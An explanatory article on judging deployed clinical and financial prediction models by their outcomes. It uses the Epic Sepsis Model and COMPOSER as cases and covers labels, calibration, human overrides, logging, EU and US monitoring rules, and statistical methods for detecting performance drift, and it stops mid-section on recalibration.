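# How deployed AI systems are evaluated by their outcomes, and what happens when the experts who correct them defer or leave

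## What is outcome feedback, and what does calibration mean here?

Outcome feedback means recording what happened after people used an AI system's output and judging the system by that record. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model can see years later who repaid, and a hospital that uses a model to warn of infection can see which patients developed one. With enough records, an organisation can test whether the model still works, adjust the probabilities it gives, or replace the model.

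An *outcome* is what happened after someone used the output, such as a death, a default or a software failure. The *developer* builds the model and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. These are often different organisations with different records. A person, such as a doctor, a loan officer or a caseworker, usually reads the output and decides what to do before the outcome occurs. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the records comes from that person's involvement.

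### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells medical record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, so a dependable warning would be very useful.

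In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients from outside the developer's own data. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they used close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan group found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

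The model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These rates imply that for every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model raised about 180 alerts, of which about 22 involved sepsis, and missed about 44 other patients with sepsis.

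Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The two sides had used different definitions of when a patient has sepsis.

### From score to label

The current version of the model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory values and other entries in the patient's record. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. A clinician then orders tests and antibiotics, examines the patient and waits, or dismisses the alert. A recorded decision that departs from the model's output is an *override*. Clinicians also fix errors in ways the system does not record as corrections, and these are *informal corrections*.

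The outcome is whether the patient then develops sepsis. Evaluators can't look this up directly, so they use a *label*, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the output. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) derived its labels from a standard set of criteria called Sepsis-3. A patient counted as a case if clinicians had ordered a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set number of hours of each other, and if a score of organ function had worsened by two points or more around the same time. A patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated was therefore labeled as not having sepsis.

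Epic had built the original model on a different label. It counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and placed the onset when a clinician intervened. In Singh's words, the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". A bill is a *proxy*, something easier to record that stands in for the outcome, and a proxy can mislead even when the calculations are correct. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to allocate extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict cost as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm overlooked many who needed help.

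Even the choice between respectable clinical definitions can change a model's score. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the same predictions from one model, covering 198,494 hospital visits, against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition that public health authorities use for surveillance.

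Some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, a problem called *selective labels*. An alert may also prompt treatment that prevents the event it predicted, which is called a *masked outcome*. One remedy is a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of cases in which the deployer withholds the model's output to see what happens without it. Hospitals may be unwilling to do this. Wong and colleagues wanted to run the old and new versions of the sepsis model side by side without showing their alerts, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

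### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Developers test most models before release, on stored data or in a controlled setting. What happens later has a looser vocabulary, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to tidy it in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the resulting NIST publication, define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. They give it three purposes:

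- to confirm that the system works reliably and as expected under real conditions;
- to track unforeseen outputs and drift;
- to find unexpected consequences of putting the system into a new or changing context.

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in the relation between its inputs and the outcome. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists ordinary causes in medicine: patients get older, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they measure and record things. Monitoring after release can detect changes that had not yet happened when the model was tested, but only if labels arrive. Rao and colleagues cite research that found these labels are often late, costly or unavailable.

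A silent test falls between the two. The model scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody on the ward sees the scores. Epic's revised sepsis model, released in 2022, has now had both silent tests and a test in live use. Epic trained this version on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing data and lets each hospital system retrain it on local records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

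In live use, the new version ranks patients much better than the old one. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems where the new version triggered the alerts and the old one ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. Most alerts were still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold.

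Silent tests agree on the ranking of whole hospital stays, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, that performance looks much worse when individual predictions are scored instead. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the AUC was 0.86 with one score per stay. It fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one, when they scored each successive prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It fell to 0.53 when they also simulated the common practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after the first. These are the worst figures for the revised model, and they come from the version without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues, who retrained theirs, got an AUC of 0.84 for single predictions over the same eight hours, though they did not average the results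 hour by hour as Tuttle's group did.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Everything so far concerns *discrimination*, the ability to rank cases correctly. *Calibration* is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases given a 30% risk, about 30% should have the event. In the invented example below, two models score the same ten patients, two of whom later have the event.

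| Patient | Risk stated by model A | Risk stated by model B | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | yes |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | yes |
| 3 | 80% | 14% | no |
| 4 | 75% | 10% | no |
| 5 | 70% | 8% | no |
| 6 | 65% | 7% | no |
| 7 | 60% | 5% | no |
| 8 | 55% | 3% | no |
| 9 | 50% | 2% | no |
| 10 | 45% | 1% | no |
| Average | 68.5% | 20% | 2 in 10 |

In all 16 possible pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, both models give the higher probability to the patient who had it, so both have an AUC of 1. But the probabilities for a group of patients also add up to an expected number of events. For patients 3 to 10, none of whom had the event, that total is five under model A and half an event under model B. A hospital that treats everyone above 50% would treat eight patients if it used model A and two if it used model B.

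Model B could be model A after *recalibration*, which means adjusting the stated probabilities to match newly observed frequencies. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change, and anyone who watches only the AUC will miss both the poor calibration and its correction. Ten patients are far too few for a real recalibration. In practice, analysts sort thousands of cases into groups by stated risk and compare each group's average stated risk with how often the outcome occurred. Yet calibration is the measure that studies of machine learning models in medicine most often leave out, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery.

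The revised sepsis model is somewhat like model A. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and they judged the model's calibration relatively poor. When they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with observed risk, the calibration error under Sepsis-3 was 0.05, which is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis (2.9%). This is acceptable if a hospital uses the score only to decide which patients to look at first, but a doctor who reads it as a probability will be misled.

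### Calibrated reliance

Some authors also apply the word "calibrated" to people's trust, meaning that users follow a model where it is right and depart from it where it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is the clearer name, since no probability need be involved. It fails when users accept outputs without judging them independently, which is called *deferral*, or when they reject correct outputs.

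Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. One doctor may blindly follow a well-calibrated model, while another may have learnt from long experience to read a poorly calibrated model's 70% as "probably fine". If the developer then recalibrates that model and nobody tells the doctor, the doctor will keep discounting figures that are now well calibrated, and decisions may get worse even though the model has improved.

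For this reason *model performance*, how good the outputs are alone, needs separating from *system performance*, how good the final decisions are after people have acted on the outputs. The link between them is the *catch rate*, the share of the model's wrong outputs that people correct before they take effect. If the model errs at rate *e*, people catch a share *c* of its errors, and they spoil a share *w* of its correct outputs, then the rate of wrong final decisions is

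*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its users correct 80 of those errors but wrongly change 9 of the 900 correct answers, which leaves 29 wrong decisions. If the users become less attentive and catch only 50 of the errors, the number of wrong decisions roughly doubles to 59, even though the model hasn't changed.

Clinicians' actions can also affect a model's measured accuracy. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the original sepsis model in 77,000 hospitalised adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. They suspect that the model was picking up signs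 that clinicians already thought a patient had sepsis, such as tests and treatments under way, in which case an evaluation that includes the later scores gives the model credit for the doctors' diagnosis.

The revised model depends less on such hints. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only what came before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. But alerts can also affect the labels. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to make the patient a sepsis case under Sepsis-3, so the alert is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, but respond that sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced. That is some reassurance, though less if the original model was already raising alerts when the earlier rates were recorded. Treatment can also bias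 the record the other way. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, are concerned with clinicians who act on a prediction and prevent the event, which makes a correct warning look like a false one.

After release, an organisation measures the combined performance of the model and the people around it. A steady rate of good decisions may come from a sound model, a worsening model whose users catch more of its errors, or an improving model whose users have stopped checking. The organisation cannot distinguish these cases from outcomes alone.

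## How do outcomes get from the field into an evaluation?

An organisation has to record what the model produced in each case and what people then did at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this later. Without this information, it can't tell a sound model from one that is getting worse while its users catch more of its errors. The organisation then waits for the outcome, matches it to its log entry, settles the doubtful cases, scores the results and decides what to change.

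COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis at the University of California, San Diego, is one hospital programme with published results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside other models used in hospitals. When COMPOSER predicts sepsis, the patient's nurse sees an alert in the hospital's Epic record system. Each nurse saw about 1.65 alerts a month.

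### Recording the prediction

A useful log entry holds the input, the model version, the output, what the user saw and what the user did.

The log has to store the input as it was when the model ran. Test results can reach a hospital record hours after the sample is taken, and staff correct entries later. If an analyst reruns the model on the updated record, the input includes information that wasn't available originally, and the score comes out too high. The log also needs the model's version number. If a vendor updates a model in June and the log doesn't show it, an analyst can't tell whether a fall in accuracy over the year came from the update or from a change in the patients.

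If a hospital stores only a model's alerts, it can't count the sepsis cases the model missed, because patients who developed sepsis without triggering an alert don't appear in the log. The hospital therefore needs to store every output, though this can seem wasteful. Duke University's Sepsis Watch, another deep-learning model, recalculates its predictions every five minutes, which makes 288 a day for each patient.

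Whether evaluators can tell what the user saw depends on how the hospital delivers the prediction. When a pop-up blocks the screen, the user has to click to close it, and that click is recorded. Sepsis Watch shows its predictions on a dashboard that rapid response nurses consult. Unless the software records who opened the dashboard, evaluators can't tell whether a warning failed or nobody read it.

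The last part, what the user did, can change how a result should be interpreted. Two Duke hospitals introduced alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Amusa and colleagues report that the system produced 175,357 alerts and had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. But nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, so the result doesn't show much about what would have happened if they had responded. Also at Duke, staff had the resources to intervene for only about a quarter of the discharges that a readmission model flagged. In San Diego, nurses acknowledged nearly all of COMPOSER's alerts promptly and usually accepted them, so it is at least plausible that the alerts affected care.

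### Waiting, linking and judging

How long an organisation must wait for outcome data depends on the outcome. COMPOSER's evaluators looked at whether staff had given the recommended early tests and treatments, how organ function had changed after 72 hours, and whether the patient died in hospital. The first is known within hours, while the last may take weeks. A bank may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults. An organisation that stops collecting outcomes too early counts cases as free of the event when it has not happened yet.

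Linking means matching each outcome to the prediction that preceded it, usually through a patient or account number and a time. The cases that fail to match are rarely a random sample. Suppose a hospital flags 200 patients and 50 of them die, a death rate of 25%. Fifteen of those deaths were among 30 patients it had transferred elsewhere, whose outcomes it can't match. The hospital would record a death rate of 17.5% if it counted the transferred patients as survivors, or 20.6% if it dropped them.

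*AI Monitoring*, a summary of discussions among US health systems convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes linking predictions to later clinical events as resource-intensive but ultimately the best way to find out whether a tool is worth having. Most of these health systems still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

Some cases remain doubtful after linking. A patient may meet the formal criteria for sepsis because of antibiotics given for another reason. Evaluators can send such cases to clinicians who read the record without seeing the model's score, with a further reviewer to settle disagreements. Without this review, even a small rate of false labels can distort the results when the outcome is rare. If 30 of 1,000 patients truly have sepsis and the criteria wrongly label 2% of the other 970 as cases, that adds about 19 false cases to the 30 real ones, and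 a perfect model would appear to miss 19 of 49. The reviewers also need a random sample of patients who didn't trigger an alert, so that they can find cases the model missed.

### Scoring and deciding

The score should suit how people use the model. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, so it ranked patients acceptably. But an oversight committee found that when the model flagged a patient as high-risk, it was wrong most of the time. A care team that receives ten alerts in a week and sees only one or two of those patients readmitted will soon stop reading the alerts.

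COMPOSER's evaluators measured system performance, scoring the care as a whole. They compared 705 days before the alerts began with 145 days after, covering 6,217 adults with sepsis. The share who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (17% in relative terms), which Amusa and colleagues translate into 22 additional survivors over five months. Use of the recommended treatments rose by five points. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the alerts from other changes, and the earlier period, which began in January 2021, included much of the pandemic. The increase in recommended treatments supports the idea that the alerts played a part, since alerts would be expected to save lives by prompting those treatments.

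What the organisation does next depends on what went wrong.

| Finding | Usual response |
|---|---|
| The model fails on one recognisable kind of case | Add a test case that every later version must pass |
| The ranking is good, but the alerts are too many or too few for the staff available | Change the threshold |
| The ranking is good, but the stated risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
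| The ranking itself is poor | Retrain on newer data or better labels |
| Decisions are no better with the model than without it | Withdraw the model |

A developer without the full record can easily choose the wrong response. Suppose patients with a stated risk of 20% have the event 10% of the time, and those with a stated risk of 40% have it 20% of the time. Halving every probability corrects the model. But if both groups have the event 15% of the time, the model no longer distinguishes between them, so rescaling won't help and it needs retraining. If the developer skips the new test case, the retrained model may repeat an error that an earlier version had overcome.

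Withdrawal can be temporary. Amusa and colleagues list a study of sepsis alerts during the pandemic, when the number of alerts rose by 43% and the hospital switched the model off for a time. It helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger such a step and on a statistical test that can separate a real decline from chance. IHI recommends fixed thresholds that lead to a formal decision on whether a tool stays in use. Such planning seems to be uncommon, since participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring said it was often unclear what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly.

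### Running a model silently

A deployer can do most of these steps in a silent run, before staff see any output. The predictions go straight into the log, and evaluators score them once the outcomes arrive. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) places these "silent shadow trials" near the end of product development, together with clinical pilots and staged rollouts. The framework was written mostly by Google employees.

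A silent run can reveal problems that a test on stored data would miss. A laboratory value in the stored record may arrive after the model has run in live use, or a unit may record temperatures in a field that the model doesn't read. The hospital can also use the run to count how many alerts a day each possible threshold would produce, and choose one that its nurses can handle.

It also gives cleaner labels, since nobody has acted on the predictions. But doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so the outcomes reflect ordinary care rather than no care.

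A silent run can't show how people will respond. The early warning score at Duke could have ranked patients well enough to pass a silent test, and nurses would still have ignored most of its alerts. A pilot on a few wards can show how staff respond before the whole hospital depends on the model. A silent run is easiest at the start, before staff depend on the alerts.

### What developers and deployers can see

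The records needed for an evaluation are usually split between two organisations. The developer knows the training data, the labels and what changed between versions, while the deployer knows what happened to the patient or the borrower. Suppose a vendor updates a sepsis model on Monday and alerts double on Tuesday. The hospital may blame a wave of influenza because it doesn't know about the update, and the vendor doesn't see the alerts.

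Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose dividing the work along the same line. Developers would track drift and the system's stability, and the organisations that adopt the system would check whether it is safe in their workflow. They concede that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. The proposal sensibly has each side monitor what it can already see, but explaining a rise in missed cases may require records from both.

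Rao and colleagues documented these difficulties at three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and in a review of 87 papers. Their catalogue reports what practitioners find hard and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Several of the barriers interrupt a particular step of the process:

- **Missing ground truth.** Besides labels that come late or never, evaluators of language models often have no reliable reference for deciding whether an answer was correct.
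- **Long tracking.** Some effects become visible only after a long time, and following them takes extra logging and longer periods of observation.
- **Fragmented logs.** When the parts of a system run on separate infrastructure, it is difficult to collect their logs in one place. The model's output and the user's response may then never meet in a single record.
- **Weak incentives.** Participants said that developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that organisations gain little by reporting incidents.

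The last of these may be the hardest to remove, because sharing data may expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Privacy can also prevent sharing between willing parties. Activity logs can contain personal data that a deployer may not legally pass on without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers not to look at the logs. Rao and colleagues cite research that makers of general-purpose models often don't know how people use their product unless a deployer monitors the use and tells them. User ratings fill some of the gap for chatbots, although workshop participants expected mainly unhappy users to respond to pop-up surveys.

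Deployers, by contrast, said they struggled to keep up with vendors' releases and to check new features before they went live. Some also didn't know which systems their employees were using, because people use personal accounts for certain questions. Neither the employer nor the developer can then connect the output to what happened at work.

IHI reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional within the hospital jointly responsible for each model. This brings together the outcome, the score and the log, but it doesn't include the vendor. Unless the law requires it, a hospital that wants notice of every new version, or a vendor that wants outcome data, has to get it written into a contract.

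### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides the duties similarly. It calls the developer a "provider" and places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must monitor how they operate, inform the provider where relevant, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That is ample time to link a sepsis alert to its outcome, but a bank that deleted its logs after six months could not link them to a default in the second year of a loan. Other laws may require the bank to keep them longer.

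Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*. These data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but the article itself doesn't require a deployer such as a hospital to share its outcomes.

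Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Incident reporting suits events that someone can recognise and trace to the system, but a model that misses a few more cases each month may not produce any one incident that someone would report.

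*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 26. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second.

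Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Holistic AI's *Entry into Force and Application* reproduces the amended timetable, which sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists neither article among the exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a regulation tracker entry, treats both as applicable since that date to providers of AI in products such as medical devices.

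That reading is correct about the timetable, but the duties probably have little practical force yet. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers have to check their systems against under Article 72. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may discourage improvement, since a provider that redesigns an old model to fix a serious fault takes on the full set of duties.

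The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The legislators said this would give providers more flexibility to suit the plan to their own organisation.

### American rules for devices and banks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI products that count as medical devices. A developer that retrains such a product might need a new review, which would discourage it from acting on outcomes. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the effect on benefits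 and risks. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The plan makes retraining easier but doesn't supply the outcomes from hospitals. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but this imposed no new duties.

Banking supervisors dealt with the split between developer and deployer earlier. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which told banks to compare models' predictions with actual outcomes, using their own outcomes even when a vendor had built the model. It also called for banks to analyse overrides, and it treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved a model's performance, as a sign that the model needed revision. The guidance was not a statute, but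 it gave the job of testing to the banks, which hold the outcome data.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the approval documents of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the documents, or about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. This finding is often repeated as the claim that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a surveillance plan. But a prospective study is more than a plan, and a company may monitor its product without mentioning it in those documents. The figure measures what developers reported publicly at approval. The share of devices actually monitored could be higher, or it could be lower if some of the promised studies never took place.

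## How can a decline be detected when outcomes are late and few?

An organisation that records every outcome may still wait a year or more to learn that its model has got worse. This is because outcomes take time to occur, and the cases in which the event happened, which are the most informative, are often a small share of the total.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a sepsis model used to flag 80% of the patients who developed sepsis (its *sensitivity*), and the hospital suspects that this has fallen to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

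*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The 5% determines the 1.96, and the 80% determines the 0.84. The answer is about 137.

Patients without sepsis don't count towards the 137. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about software that scans the records of AI agents for violations: only confirmed violations help to estimate its sensitivity, and even 100 of them leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 8.5 points if the true sensitivity is 85%. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 6,850 patients to find 137 cases. At 1,000 admissions a month, that takes nearly seven months, plus the time to follow up the last patients. A bank with 1,000 new loans a month, a 2% default rate and a one-year wait for each outcome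 would need about 19 months to observe 137 defaults.

Detecting a smaller decline, from 80% to 75%, takes much longer because it requires about 528 cases, or more than two years of admissions. The formula assumes that the old 80% is known exactly. If the hospital estimated it from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 294 cases from each period to detect even the larger decline.

Labels can arrive after a fixed delay, as with periodic audits, or after a random one, as when cases queue for review. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes both from a third situation, in which reviewers have time to label only a fraction of the cases. If they can label a random quarter, the hospital needs 27,400 patients instead of 6,850.

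### Changes in the inputs

The inputs, unlike the outcomes, are available at once, so many organisations monitor those. Financial firms commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each band of a variable before (*b*) and after (*a*) release:

PSI = sum over bands of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*).

If the shares of patients in three age bands move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index is 0.24. That is above 0.2, the usual threshold for a significant shift according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

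A shift in the inputs does not necessarily make predictions worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags across them did not consistently raise the error rate beyond the tolerance. Moving the digits within the image did, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

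Predictions can also get worse while the inputs look the same. If a new treatment halves the death rate, this year's patients may look like last year's in the data, but a model trained on last year's deaths will overstate their risk. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure with a classifier of mental-health data. As the classifier's performance fell, tests on its three most important inputs raised no alarms. A test on all 22 inputs raised occasional alarms, but it had also done so before the decline, and the alarms were unrelated to the decline's size. A check that used outcomes to measure the classifier's precision detected the decline soon after it began if the outcomes were available instantly. When they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental health, the check raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

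Better statistics can only partly make up for late and scarce outcomes. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that, without labels, the only shift anyone can identify is a change in the inputs. Some methods try to separate harmful input shifts from harmless ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictive models as the warning sign and reports promising results on hospital data. But if a treatment changes outcomes without changing the inputs, such a method has nothing to detect. Input monitoring is most useful as a prompt to collect labels sooner.

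### Separate tests for changed data and worse performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a separate test for each question. The first hypothesis is that the data have not changed:

*P*₀ = *P*₁,

where *P*₀ is the distribution of cases before release and *P*₁ the distribution afterwards. The second is that performance has not fallen by more than a tolerable amount:

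*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ,

where *M* is a measure such as accuracy and τ is the largest drop that clinicians would accept. The analyst rejects a hypothesis only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it. With a tolerance of five points, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% should not raise an alarm however many patients the hospital has, whereas an ordinary test for any difference would eventually detect it.

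The first test needs no labels if it compares only inputs, but the second needs labels from both periods. Dolin and colleagues would run the second test only after the first has found a change. This saves labels, but if only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, a first test on inputs alone will miss the change and the hospital will not run the second. They also describe a version of the first test that compares inputs and outcomes together, but it needs labels too. A hospital is safer if it regularly labels a small random sample, whether or not the inputs have changed.

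Another test can detect declines that an average conceals. The analyst marks each prediction right or wrong and checks whether the errors now fall on different kinds of patients. This can expose a model that has got worse for young women and better for everyone else. An analyst can get labels sooner by using an earlier outcome as a proxy, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, though the link between the proxy and the later outcome may weaken. All the tests require cases within each period to be independent and to come from one distribution, so they are poorly suited to a decline that happens gradually within a period.

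### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page devised in 1954 for continuous inspection, suits gradual or undated changes better because it adds up small discrepancies case by case. A simple version for predicted risks is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *p*ₜ − *k*).

Here *y* is 1 if patient *t* had the event and 0 otherwise, *p* is the predicted risk, and *k* is a small allowance for chance. The chart gives an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, the true risk has risen to 20%, and *k* is 0.05. *S* then grows by 0.05 per patient on average and reaches a limit of 5 after about 100 patients. If the predicted risks are still accurate, *S* tends to fall back to zero. A second chart with the signs reversed detects predicted risks that are too high.

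In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a version that allows for every possible starting date for the change. They set the limit by simulating outcomes for a model that has not declined, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays near a chosen level. They tested the method on past records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on patients up to May 2019 and started monitoring in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm set at 20%.

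Judging by the chart, the change seems to have begun in May 2020, but the alarm came late that year. Detection took about half a year even though the method requires outcomes to be known immediately. Possible causes of the change included new practices for anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. Feng and colleagues left out patients who had received extra preventive drugs, because treatment alters the labels.

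### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

An ordinary test is designed for one look at the data, but a monitoring team looks every month. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated a model whose calibration never changed and calculated a fresh 95% interval each month for three years. Each interval had a 5% chance of missing the true value and misleading the team, and at least one of the 36 intervals missed it in 82% to 86% of the runs.

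*Anytime-valid* tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often and however long the team looks. One way to build them resembles a series of bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and each month multiplies it by

*E* = probability of the month's outcomes if the model has got worse / probability if it has not.

If the model has not got worse, the stake does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the stake every day and raise an alarm only if it reaches 20.

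Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same idea to error rates. Their method gives a warning when

*L*ₜ > *U* + ε,

where *U* is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate before release, *L* is a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since release, and ε is the tolerated increase. The caution has a price. In one of their simulations, a test set of 1,000 cases left about 2.5 points of uncertainty in *U*. With a tolerance of five points, the live error rate had to be demonstrably 7.5 points above the measured baseline before the warning came.

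Labels may arrive late or in batches, and not every case needs one. The cases must be independent, though, and the guarantee covers unlabelled cases only if the labelled ones are representative. A long record of good results can also hide a recent decline. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then doubles, the average since release takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15%. Analysts can avoid this by starting a new test at regular intervals, but the guarantee is then weaker and applies to the average time between false alarms.

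Related tests look for particular kinds of change. *WATCH* (2025) runs a main monitor and a second one on the inputs. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for changes in calibration. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so someone still has to check whether it has improved or worsened.

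### Recalibration by intercept and slope

The usual calculation for recalibration works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The formula is

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(stated odds).

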